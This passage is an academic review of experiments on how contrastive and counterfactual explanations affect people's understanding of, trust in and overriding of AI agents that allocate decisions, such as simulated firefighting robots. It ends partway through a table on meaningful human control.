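In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict. Their 245 participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot then judged whether the man may pull the lever and gave a reason based on one of three principles: avoid actions that are bad in themselves, bring about the best outcome, or do not cause harm.

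About half of the participants got only this judgement. The others got a contrastive explanation, which also gave the robot's judgement of leaving the lever alone. In the do-no-harm version, for example, the robot said that pulling the lever is wrong because the man would cause one person's death. The contrastive explanation added that doing nothing is permissible because he would not cause the five deaths.

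Participants then predicted the robot's view of a new case, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge. They rated how likely the robot was to approve of pushing, of refraining, of both or of neither. People who had read about a principle based on the best outcome were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing than people who had read about one based on actions that are bad in themselves, even though both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible. Participants had therefore learned something about the robot's reasoning and applied it to the new case.

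The contrastive version made no significant difference to understanding, though two comparisons came close to significance. With the do-no-harm principle, the contrast made people somewhat more inclined to expect, correctly, that the robot would permit refraining. With the principle about bad actions, it made them somewhat more inclined to expect that the robot would permit neither option, which is wrong because the explanation had stated that doing nothing is not bad in itself.

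The experiment had around 40 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Krarup and colleagues also suggest that people may have worked out the contrast themselves, which is plausible when there are only two options. If an agent tells its supervisor "I pass this decision to you because its sensitivity is above 3.5", the supervisor can work out that the agent would have kept the decision if its sensitivity had been 3.4. An explicit contrast may add little to an explanation that already contains the rule. According to Winikoff, an earlier study of autonomous driving also found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive explanations and ordinary answers to "why?".

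### Explaining why a likely mistake is a mistake

The best evidence that contrastive explanations can teach people something comes from a task with more than two options. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities. The AI suggests pilates for her, while many people would choose resistance training.

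The system predicts this likely choice and uses it as the foil. To do so, it scores how well an exercise y suits a character x:

f(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g lists how well the exercise matches the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and w lists the weight given to each match. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices and another from untrained people's choices. The "fact" is the exercise that scores highest under the expert's weights. The "foil" is the exercise, other than the fact, that scores highest under the untrained people's weights.

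The system then compares the two exercises item by item, using the expert's weights for both. With invented numbers, the comparison for Natalie might look like this:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Group and indoor activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | +2 |

The contrastive explanation covers only the rows where the exercises differ. GPT-4, a language model, uses these rows to write that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The standard explanation, which the researchers call "unilateral", gives every reason for pilates without mentioning resistance training.

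The researchers recruited 800 people online and analysed the answers of 628, in five groups. One group had no AI and one got unilateral explanations. The other three got contrastive explanations, each with a different foil. In one group, the foil was the predicted choice, which the system presented as what "many people" would choose. In another, it was a random exercise. In the third, it was the participant's own choice, which they had to enter before they saw the AI's suggestion. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 in their assigned condition, then another five alone. The researchers set the AI's suggestions so that 10 of the 14 were right.

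| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

(The percentages take into account how well people did on the first five questions.)

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than people who had seen unilateral explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five, which is modest but notable after only 14 examples. The contrast group was not clearly less accurate during the task, when the two groups got 56% and 58% right. People who saw unilateral explanations did not learn significantly more than people who had no AI.

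Comparisons with the no-AI group need some caution. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the AI groups, which probably makes those groups look a little better. The comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations doesn't have this problem.

The groups with unilateral explanations, random foils and predicted foils felt about equally competent, and among everyone who had AI support, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. So we can't tell from the high ratings that Silva and colleagues collected for condition-based contrasts whether people learned more from them.

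The contrasts also did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and less popular with untrained people, so participants compared two bad options and tended to take the one the AI recommended. Buçinca and colleagues therefore advise showing such explanations only when the AI is confident. They tested learning immediately after the task, so they don't know whether the benefit lasts. The task was also full of reusable facts, such as that pilates improves flexibility, and the benefit might be smaller in a task with less to learn.

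Participants learned how to choose exercises, not how the AI works. For a firefighting supervisor, the equivalent would be a better sense of which decisions a person should make. A supervisor can learn this from the agent only if its threshold is sensible. One who learned from the more autonomous agent would conclude that no rescue decision needs a person as long as the temperature is below the limit.

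### Leaving out what the foil makes irrelevant

Winikoff's method also drops the reasons that fact and foil share, but it explains an agent's own actions. The agent's program is a tree in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it, down to single actions. The full explanation of an action contains the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, and the preferences that determined each choice leading to it.

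If the person names a foil, the agent looks for the point where the paths to the fact and the foil separate. Its explanation omits the goals and choices above that point because they would have been the same for either action. It also omits the conditions for earlier actions, assuming that a person who asks about this action had no objection to the ones before it. In the coffee example, both staff cards lead to the kitchen, so the explanation omits the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

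Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much shorter contrastive explanations would usually be than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew any further, so the difference in length increased with the complexity of the agent.

Shorter, contrastive explanations did not clearly improve understanding in a survey by Winikoff. Of the 161 people who responded, he analysed the 104 who passed the attention checks and gave consistent answers about trust. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each, and got full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They rated how well they understood the system in a single question, but did not have to predict what the robot or drone would do. The contrastive group rated their understanding significantly higher than the full group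 did in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). With six tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full group did. On a five-point scale, its median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 in the full group. The medians of the group without explanations were in between, and not significantly different from either. The long explanations may have lowered trust more than the contrastive ones raised it. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who had read nothing.

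### When the explanation answers a different question

At the end of the survey, all participants saw both explanations of each action and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation fails if it assumes a foil that the person never considered. In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. Its contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." That answers "why didn't you toss the pancake in the air?", the foil in the program. But someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake now instead of waiting would want to know that the first side was done, and the filter removed that reason.

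The other scenario where people preferred the full explanation also fits this suggestion. A drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station yet. Most people would probably have wondered why the drone didn't guide the rescuer, and the explanation doesn't mention the low battery. But when the robot mixed ingredients by hand because it had no mixer, the foil was easy to guess, and people preferred the contrastive explanation.

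This interpretation is still after the fact. Participants never said which alternative they had in mind, so we can't check whether those who had thought of tossing the pancake preferred the short explanation.

### Asking for the foil or predicting it

Letting the person name the foil, the remedy Winikoff recommends, can have drawbacks. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who first had to enter their own choice got a foil that matched their thinking perfectly, but they learned no more than people who got a predicted foil. They also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI.

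There are two reasons not to treat this result as evidence against asking for contrasts. First, these participants got a contrast only when they disagreed with the AI. They got a unilateral explanation when they had already chosen the exercise it suggested, so they saw fewer contrasts overall. Second, they had to commit to a choice 14 times and then read why the AI's choice was better, whereas a supervisor who asks "why not me?" chose to raise the question and may welcome the answer.

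Predicting the foil saves people the extra step, but the prediction can be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues used one model for everyone, although untrained people's choices varied widely. Even so, people learned somewhat more with predicted foils than with random ones (47% against 41%), though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers note that their random foils were fairly reasonable because almost any exercise would do a character some good. A random medical treatment would usually not be a useful foil for a doctor.

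It is also unclear why the predicted foils helped. They may have matched what participants were thinking, or people may benefit from reading why a common mistake is wrong even when they weren't about to make it. The second possibility would make developers' work easier, because they would need to know only which mistakes are common, not what a particular person has in mind. Researchers could test the two possibilities by recording people's first choices without showing them to the AI, then checking whether people learned more when the predicted foil happened to match their choice.

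With one agent and one supervisor, the foil is the other party, so there is usually no need to ask for it or predict it. But if several officers in a brigade could take over, "why you?" has several possible foils.

But a contrastive explanation also contributes less when the foil is obvious. Buçinca and colleagues expect such explanations to be most valuable when there are many options and the foil is harder to guess. Contrastive explanations of the robot's trolley judgements, which involved only two options, showed no clear benefit. For a two-way allocation, choosing which of several possible changes to mention is harder than choosing the foil, since each change reveals a different part of the rule to the supervisor.

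### How much a supervisor has time to read

None of these four experiments put people under time pressure, so the length of the explanations is the only evidence on whether a supervisor could use them during a fire. Contrastive explanations are not always shorter. The contrastive explanations about the trolley were longer than the alternative because they added a second judgement. In Buçinca and colleagues' example for Natalie, the contrastive and unilateral explanations are each about 70 words long. Brevity therefore can't be the whole reason people learned more from the contrastive ones.

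At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, 70 words take 18 seconds to read, during which three minutes pass in the firefighting simulation. Reading "If the victim had been close to the fire source, I would have made this decision myself" takes about four seconds. Silva and colleagues found no difference in completion time between their groups, including those with and without explanations, but their participants had no time limit and may have skimmed.

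### A test for explained allocations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand an allocation between a person and an agent when it is explained contrastively. Wu's student experiment used contrastive explanations in the firefighting simulation but did not test comprehension. The closest evidence from that simulation comes from the study by Verhagen and colleagues, in which only about half of the participants noticed any difference between the two agents, which suggests much room for improvement.

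The trolley experiment is a model for the missing test. Participants would supervise either the cautious or the more autonomous agent through a series of decisions. One group would see only the allocations. The other three would also see a bar chart with the threshold marked, a condition-based contrast, or both. Half of each group would have only a few seconds to read. The explanations would then stop, and participants would predict who gets each new decision.

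The new decisions should include some that catch people who have learned too simple a rule. Suppose the cautious agent has said, with 50 minutes left, "If the temperature had been below the safety limit, I would have made this decision myself." The sentence is true, but a supervisor might conclude that the agent keeps every rescue decision when the temperature is below the limit. With 20 minutes left, a temperature below the limit and a victim far from the fire source, the score is

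6.47 − 0.050 × 20 − 1.91 = 3.56,

and the agent hands over the decision. If the contrast group got such cases wrong more often than the group with the chart, the contrasts would be giving people a false picture of the rule, however clear they seemed.

The same experiment could cover the other two senses of understanding. Participants would rate how well they understood the agent before making their predictions, so that researchers could compare the ratings with the results. At the end, participants would allocate some decisions without the agent, and researchers could compare these allocations with the comfort-based benchmark of 4.2. It would also help to ask participants, before each explanation, what they had expected the agent to do. This would show whether the obvious foil is the one they have in mind.

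To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Buçinca and colleagues found between contrastive and unilateral explanations, researchers would need about 130 people per group, or 520 for the four groups. That is far more people than students can usually bring into a laboratory for a project, but fewer than the 800 whom Buçinca and colleagues recruited online.

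## Effects on trust and on overriding the agent

The only direct test of contrastive explanations for allocations, by Wu, had just 40 participants. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the robot's abilities more and overrode it less often, but the evidence for both differences is weaker than it first appears. Even if the differences were real, they wouldn't show that the explanations made anyone a better supervisor, because the robot allocated almost every decision sensibly.

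### Wu's experiment

Wu recruited 40 university students through personal connections. Each supervised the simulated firefighting robot during one rescue in a building with 14 offices and 11 injured victims. For 20 students, the robot explained its allocations with the bar chart of feature contributions. The other 20 also saw a set of altered feature values that would have reversed the allocation.

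Afterwards, the students rated the robot on 16 attributes, eight for capacity trust and eight for moral trust, and answered eight questions about their satisfaction with the explanations. The simulation logged their overrides, which Wu divided by the number of allocations to get an override rate. These are the averages:

| Measure | Chart only | Chart and altered values | Wu's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
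| Capacity trust (up to 7) | 5.38 | 5.82 | 0.029 |
| Moral trust (up to 7) | 5.05 | 5.39 | 0.55 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.59 | 0.97 |
| Override rate | 6% | 1.6% | 0.092 |

Wu concludes that the contrasts significantly increased capacity trust, and that the other differences were not significant.

Wu suggests that people in the contrastive group understood the robot better, which may have led them to agree with it and so override it less. Wu also suggests that better understanding may have made them less satisfied, because they disliked the robot's decisions once they understood them. These two explanations don't fit together well, since people who dislike a robot's decisions should override it more. Some participants complained about slow messages, but the robot presumably sent them at the same speed in both groups. Perhaps the second set of values gave people more to read without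 showing them what the robot would have done.

Higher capacity trust doesn't require better understanding either. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, found that participants preferred counterfactual explanations to explanations of consequences, partly because the counterfactual ones made the robot seem intelligent. A robot that can list alternative values may look more capable even to someone who ignores the values.

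### Checking the statistics

Wu's thesis contains enough figures to recalculate some of the results. (The calculations below are not Wu's own.)

For three of the four measures, Wu used a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of averages. This test has one version for separate groups and another for paired measurements, such as the same person's trust before and after an explanation. Wu's groups consisted of different people, so the first version was the right one, but the published numbers look like those of the paired version.

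The check for age differences between the groups shows this most clearly. Wu reports a test statistic of 0 and a p-value of 0.32. In the version of the test for separate groups, a statistic of 0 would mean that everyone in one group was older than everyone in the other, but 37 of the 40 students were in the same age bracket. A paired test gives exactly these numbers if only one pair differs in age. For capacity trust, Wu reports a statistic of 142 and a p-value of 0.029, which a one-sided paired test reproduces if one of the 20 pairs was tied. With the version for separate groups, a statistic of 142 would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.12.

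The result of a paired test depends on who is paired with whom. When the groups consist of unrelated people, only the order of the rows in the data file determines the pairs.

The correct Wilcoxon test would need everyone's individual ratings. A t-test needs only the averages and the standard deviations, which were 0.76 in the chart group and 0.67 in the contrastive group. Wu avoided it because the ratings did not meet its assumptions, so the result is approximate:

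t = (5.82 − 5.38) / √(0.76²/20 + 0.67²/20) = 0.44 / 0.227 = 1.94

The two-sided p-value is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.90 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and quite a large one.

Wu expected trust and satisfaction to rise, so tested only for increases. Satisfaction fell, and its p-value of 0.97 shows only that there was no sign of an increase. The two-sided p-value for the same data is 0.056. Capacity trust rose by 0.61 standard deviations, and satisfaction fell by 0.62. Wu's experiment therefore provides about as much evidence that people like the contrastive explanations less as that they trust the robot's abilities more. Wu mentions both changes in the abstract but calls only the increase in trust significant.

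Most of the difference in moral trust between the groups seems to come from one participant in the chart group, who scored 0. This person probably marked every moral attribute as not fitting a robot, which the questionnaire allowed. Without that score, the chart group's average rises from 5.05 to 5.32, and the difference shrinks from 0.34 to 0.07.

The override rates also depend on a few people. The students in the chart group had about 13 allocations each and made 16 overrides altogether. The published spread of the data implies that seven or eight of them made all 16. The contrastive group made about four overrides, probably from three people. With 20 people in each group, a difference between eight and three could easily be chance.

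### Five theses with one control group

Wu was one of five students at Delft University of Technology who submitted bachelor's theses on this simulation in June 2024. Each compared a variation of the explanations with the bar chart:

- Pandeva used global explanations.
- Pietroianu put the information from the chart into text.
- Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the text and simplified the chart as each type of decision recurred.
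- Negrilă (2024), in *The influence of on-demand explanations on human trust*, displayed the chart only if the participant pressed a button for extra information.

The five theses each report 40 participants, but they may all have used the same 20 people as the chart group, which would make the total 120 rather than 200. Pietroianu explains that the chart group's data were collected first because other studies were going to use them too, and Wu, Pietroianu and Ibanez report practically identical averages for that group. Wu writes that participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, which is hard to reconcile with a control group that already existed.

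Three of the theses give averages that can be set side by side:

| Explanation | Capacity trust | Moral trust | Satisfaction | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only (shared group) | 5.38 | 5.05 | 3.89 | 6% |
| Contrastive (Wu) | 5.82 | 5.39 | 3.59 | 1.6% |
| Text (Pietroianu) | 5.89 | 5.73 | 4.08 | 8% |
| Adaptive (Ibanez) | 5.53 | 5.73 | 3.82 | 2.9% |

Capacity trust is higher in all three new groups than in the shared chart-only group. One possible reason is that the chart explains allocations poorly. Another is that the 20 people who saw only the chart happened to trust this robot a little less, in which case almost any new explanation would seem to increase trust. The text and adaptive groups average 5.71, only 0.11 below Wu's contrastive group.

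The text explanations especially complicate Wu's result, because they contained no contrasts, yet the increase in capacity trust was at least as large. Pietroianu did not test the significance of this increase, but the same t-test as before gives a p-value of about 0.03. However, the people who read the text were more inclined to trust technology in general and had more education, so the explanations may not have caused the increase. A trusting disposition doesn't explain the contrastive group's higher ratings, because that group was if anything slightly less inclined to trust technology than the chart group.

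Pandeva, Ibanez and Negrilă found no significant differences on any of the four measures. Negrilă's poster also reports only a low correlation between how often people asked for the chart and how much they trusted the robot. Together with Wu's four tests, this makes 16 tests. If they were independent and none of the explanations had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be

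1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%.

The tests are not independent, because they share a control group and people who trust a robot also tend to be satisfied with its explanations. The chance of a false positive is therefore probably lower than it would be for independent tests, but it is still too high for a single p-value of 0.029 to be convincing, even if that p-value were correct.

The lack of significant results elsewhere isn't strong evidence against an effect. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Wu observed. An 80% chance would require about 45 people per group. Small experiments that do find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because only a large observed difference can reach significance. It is reasonable to conclude that contrasts might raise capacity trust modestly, and that Wu's experiment justifies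 a larger one.

Larger experiments on related explanations are inconclusive. The 72-person firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues found no effect of explanations on trust. Winikoff's contrastive explanations produced higher trust than full explanations, but not significantly higher trust than no explanation.

### Trusting a robot that is right

If a larger experiment confirmed that contrastive explanations raise trust and reduce overrides, whether those effects were desirable would depend on how often the robot was wrong.

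The robot in these theses hardly ever allocated wrongly. Ibanez gives its allocation threshold as 4.1, almost the same as the benchmark of 4.2, so nearly every allocation was appropriate by that standard. The robot also worked competently, and both Pandeva and Ibanez suggest that its behaviour may have earned people's trust regardless of the explanations. Average capacity trust was above 5 out of 7 in every group with a published average.

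The override rate mixes two abilities that a supervisor needs, correcting wrong allocations and leaving right ones alone. Let w be the share of allocations that are wrong, h the share of wrong allocations that the supervisor overrides, and f the share of right allocations that the supervisor overrides. Then

override rate = w × h + (1 − w) × f.

If the robot makes no mistakes, w is 0 and the override rate equals f. Every override is then unnecessary, and the experiment can't measure h, the share of mistakes that supervisors would catch.

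Suppose an explanation lowers f, the rate at which people override correct allocations, from 6% to 2%, but also lowers h, the rate at which they override wrong ones, from 80% to 30%. With a perfect robot, the override rate would fall from 6% to 2%, much as it did in Wu's experiment, and the explanation would seem to save people some unnecessary work. But if the robot allocated 20 out of 100 decisions wrongly, the same people would correct 16 of the 20 mistakes without the explanation and only 6 with it. The explanation would then be dangerous, which an experiment with a perfect robot could not reveal because there would be no mistakes to correct.

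Either a rise or a fall in the override rate can easily be interpreted as an improvement, as the two theses show. Wu takes the lower rate in the contrastive group as a possible sign of better understanding. Pietroianu, whose text group overrode the robot more often than the chart group did, takes the higher rate as a sign of healthy scepticism and engagement. Both interpretations are possible, but neither thesis can support its own without a robot that participants sometimes should override. Pietroianu's text group also reported higher trust while overriding the robot more often, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

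Researchers could use the existing simulation to fix this. With a threshold of 5.0, for example, the robot would keep some decisions that it should hand over according to the benchmark. If contrasts help people supervise, participants should take back more of those decisions without taking back more of the others. They should also trust this robot less than one with a threshold of 4.2.

### An AI that was often wrong

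*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants had good reason to distrust the AI. The experiment concerned medical assessments instead of allocations, but like Wu's, it compared a chart of important features alone with the chart plus changed feature values.

Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. They assessed how far the person could move and whether they used other parts of the body to compensate. A neural network suggested a score for each. In one condition, a chart showed the three features that mattered most to the network's score and compared the patient's affected arm with the unaffected one. In the other, the system also described in words how those features would have to change for the score to be different.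 For example, one score would have changed from full to limited range of motion if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow had been lower.

The software generated three such counterfactuals for each case. Lee and Chew let it alter only the most important features and used data from patients' normal movements to limit the range of the changes, which kept it from proposing impossible changes. Each counterfactual came with the output it would have produced, unlike the altered values in Wu's experiment.

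Each participant tried both systems. When the AI was right, people made better assessments with either explanation than they did alone. When it was wrong, they did worse with either explanation than they did alone, but the counterfactuals limited the damage. Lee and Chew measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. This is how far the score fell below the participants' unaided performance when the AI was wrong:

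| Participants | Feature chart | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

People relied on the AI's wrong outputs 21% less with counterfactuals than with the feature chart. With counterfactuals, therapists performed nearly as well as they did unaided, while laypeople still performed much worse than they did unaided, perhaps because judging whether a proposed change in a shoulder angle makes sense takes some expertise.

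Trust moved in the opposite direction from Wu's experiment. Participants gave the system with the feature chart an average trust score of 73.78 out of 100, but the system with counterfactuals only 45.20. Lee and Chew consider the lower score more appropriate because the AI was right in only three of the eight cases, or 37.5%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since someone who rates their trust at 45 out of 100 isn't necessarily estimating that the AI is right 45% of the time. But since the AI was wrong more often than right, lower trust was surely better.

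The lower trust might also reflect annoyance. In a summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Lee (2023) reports that people found the counterfactuals less useful than the feature explanations, thought they took more effort, and were less keen to use them. But people did better with the system's help when it was right, so they weren't simply ignoring it out of dislike.

Together, the two experiments suggest, but do not establish, that contrasts raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one, as an explanation should. The experiments differ in their tasks, participants and measures, and the second had only 17 people. To test the idea, researchers would have to vary the quality of the AI within a single experiment. In both experiments, people liked the added contrasts less than the feature chart alone, although the ratings that Silva and colleagues collected suggest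 the opposite.

### Later evidence on reliance

No published study appears to have repeated Lee and Chew's experiment. The closest later test is *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which measured trust by how much people relied on the AI, because questionnaires about trust can be unreliable. It compared a group that saw no explanations with groups that saw one of two types of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives a single changed value, as in "if 60 minutes had been left, I would have made this decision myself." An interval counterfactual gives a range, as in "if 60 minutes or more had been left".

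Only the interval counterfactuals significantly increased reliance, though the point counterfactuals showed a non-significant trend in the same direction. The effect of the intervals disappeared when key features were hidden from participants. The firefighting agents could easily give intervals, because their formulas contain exact cut-offs, but a supervisor would need to see the current time, temperature and distance to use them. Wu's simulation did display these. Like a fall in the override rate, an increase in reliance is an improvement only where the AI is reliable.

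Earlier results also conflict. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* cites experiments in which counterfactuals increased trust and others in which they did not. In the large exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, contrasts did not make people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, which seems to contradict Lee and Chew.

The difference may come from what the explanations let people check. Buçinca and colleagues' system gave reasons why its choice was better than an alternative, even when its choice was wrong. Lee and Chew's system identified which movements would have changed the score, and people could compare these with the video. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this interpretation. In an exploratory study, overreliance fell as the explanations made the AI's mistakes easier to spot. The two new groups had only 15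 and 16 people, but the result makes sense because people have little reason to follow an AI they know is wrong.

A condition-based contrast can make a poor allocation easier to spot in the same way. Suppose the more autonomous agent keeps a rescue decision with 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim. Its score is 4.47, so by the benchmark the supervisor should have the decision. The agent explains:

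> "If only 29 minutes had been left, I would have passed this decision to you."

A supervisor who thinks people should take over much earlier can immediately see that the threshold is too high, which the bar chart would not have shown.

### Explanations that persuade

The same sentence could also reassure a supervisor. It sounds as though the agent has a careful rule for involving people, and someone with no firm view about the right number of minutes may accept 29 without thinking. An explanation can increase trust by sounding reasonable, whether or not the allocation is good.

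*Fool Me Once?* (2024) provides evidence of this from medicine. In a large experiment, clinicians used an AI that explained its advice with text, highlighted parts of an image, or both. The text explanations led to severe overreliance, although they could be helpful when combined with the highlighted images. An explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether its quality matched that of the advice. A convincing explanation of wrong advice does harm because a poor one could have alerted the clinician to the error.

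This is a reason to be cautious about Pietroianu's finding that text produced higher trust than a chart. The text only listed the same feature contributions as the chart, and its readers overrode the robot slightly more often, so there is no sign that it misled them. But developers who want their agents to explain allocations in fluent sentences, as a language model would, can't assume that higher trust ratings mean better supervision. The risk is probably greater for consequence-based contrasts than for condition-based ones, because a supervisor can compare "if only 29 minutes had been left" with the agent's later behaviour but can't check "if you had decided, the victim would have died".

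One remedy for excessive trust is to give users reasons against the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that did this when a user's trust reached 8 out of 10. These counter-explanations reduced overreliance and made people's final decisions more accurate in almost all the settings tested. In the same study, explanations supporting the AI's answer made people less likely to reject good advice, especially when their trust was low.

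For an allocation, a counter-explanation would give the supervisor a reason to take the decision back. In the case with 40 minutes left, the agent could say:

> "I am keeping this decision, but many people would want to make it themselves in a fire this hot."

This is invented, but the survey behind the 4.2 benchmark would support something like it. An agent can't ask for a trust rating before every allocation during a fire, so it would need another signal, such as a long series of allocations without an override. That signal is ambiguous too, because a supervisor who never overrides a well-calibrated agent is doing nothing wrong. Developers would also have to limit how often the agent argues against its own allocations, or supervisors would spend their time reading objections to correct ones.

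## Effects on responsibility and human control

A supervisor who takes a decision back from an agent makes it themselves, so overrides are evidence about responsibility as well as trust. But they capture only part of responsibility. Suppose an agent keeps a rescue decision, leaves the firefighters outside, and the victim dies. The supervisor may feel responsible for the death even if they couldn't have prevented it, and a questionnaire can record that feeling. Whether they acted responsibly depends instead on whether they checked the decision and took it back if a person should have made it. An inquiry may later blame them regardless of what they felt or did, even if they had no time to read the agent's message.

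An inquiry also requires an account of what happened. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, borrows a distinction from Richard Mulgan, who writes about public accountability. Mulgan holds that accountability includes responsibility but, unlike responsibility, requires people to explain their actions and can't be shared. An agent that records why it allocated each decision can help a supervisor give such an account, but can't give it for them.

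To meet the knowledge condition of responsibility, a supervisor must foresee what could happen under each option and know that the decision is theirs. Supervisors can easily overlook this second part when the agent allocates a decision to itself. Verhagen and colleagues want explanations to make people aware that they are in control of, and responsible for, all outcomes, including those of the agent's own decisions. A supervisor who thinks the decision belongs to the robot lacks this awareness, even if they understand fires well.

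A list of possible consequences helps people meet one part of the condition, foreseeing outcomes, and a condition-based contrast can help with another, knowing when a decision will be theirs. For example, if the more autonomous agent has explained that it would have handed over a rescue decision with only 29 minutes left, the supervisor knows they must step in to decide earlier.

### What people did when the agent described the consequences

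Verhagen and colleagues tested explanations of consequences with 72 participants recruited from their university and through personal contacts. Of these, 68 were under 35. Each participant supervised both the cautious agent and the more autonomous one, in two simulated fires of up to 15 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the agents and the fires.

Participants also belonged to one of three groups, each given a different explanation. One got only the basic message, with the allocation and the predicted moral sensitivity. Another also got the bar chart of feature contributions. The third got a similar-looking graphic showing the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written by hand before the experiment.

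These were the significant effects:

| Measure | Effect of the agent's autonomy | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | None | None |
| Moral trust | Higher in the cautious agent | None |
| Stated agreement with the allocations | Higher with the cautious agent | None |
| Share of allocations that people left alone | Higher with the cautious agent | Lower when the agent explained consequences |
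| Control score | Higher with the cautious agent | None |

People who read about consequences overrode the agents more often than people in the other two groups (p < 0.05 for both comparisons). In most of the extra overrides, people took a decision for themselves rather than returning one to the agent. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that there would be less agreement when the more autonomous agent explained consequences, which makes a chance finding somewhat less likely.

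Another test in the study, on individual decisions, gave a much smaller p-value (below 0.0001). It deserves less weight because it treats all decisions as independent, even though one person who likes to take charge can contribute many overrides. The published statistics imply that the test covered about 1,900 decisions, or 26 per participant. The association was also weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

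With the more autonomous agent, the effect was strongest above a moral sensitivity of 4.1. As the score rose beyond that point, people who read about consequences took back a growing share of the decisions the agent had kept. The share stayed flat in the other two groups. This pattern is encouraging because, by the benchmark of 4.2, people should take back these decisions. But the researchers read it off a graph in which some points represent only 12 decisions, and they did not test it separately.

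The same group also took back more decisions at most of the lower scores, where leaving them with the agent is better by the benchmark. With the cautious agent, every decision people took back had a score of 3.5 or less. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to step in generally, especially when the stakes were high.

Even so, participants stepped in too rarely. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions with scores of 4.2 or more, participants across all three groups took back only 27% of them on average. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, which means that some participants took back most of these decisions and many took back few or none.

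Many participants may not have realised that one agent needed closer supervision. Only 53% noticed a difference between the agents, although one passed on 71% of decisions and the other 19%. Of the 38 people who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. The higher moral trust and agreement support this, but the stated preferences add little because a split of 22 to 11 has a p-value of about 0.08 and almost half of the participants had no basis for a preference.

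### Taking a decision and feeling responsible for it

The researchers also conclude that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when agents explain consequences. They base this mainly on participants' behavior. Participants did rate their own and the agent's moral responsibility for bad outcomes, but the published results don't compare these ratings between the three groups, so we don't know whether the people who overrode the agent more often also felt more responsible.

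In interviews with 22 participants, five people who had read about consequences explained their overrides by referring to human control and responsibility. One of them argued that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Four people with the bar chart gave similar reasons, and nobody with the basic message did. The numbers are too small to show a difference between the first two groups, but they suggest that more information of either type may prompt people to think about who should decide.

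The ratings would have been hard to interpret anyway. The questions were about bad outcomes such as the loss of victims, but most participants rescued everyone, and the simulated firefighters turned back whenever somebody sent them into too much danger. Most participants were therefore rating their responsibility for something that hadn't happened, and they might answer differently after a death.

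### A score that equals its weakest component

The explanations had no significant effect on meaningful human control (p = 0.17), despite their effect on overrides. The reason may lie partly in how Verhagen and colleagues calculated the control score. They measured five components and converted each to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Component | How the researchers measured it | How often it was the lowest |
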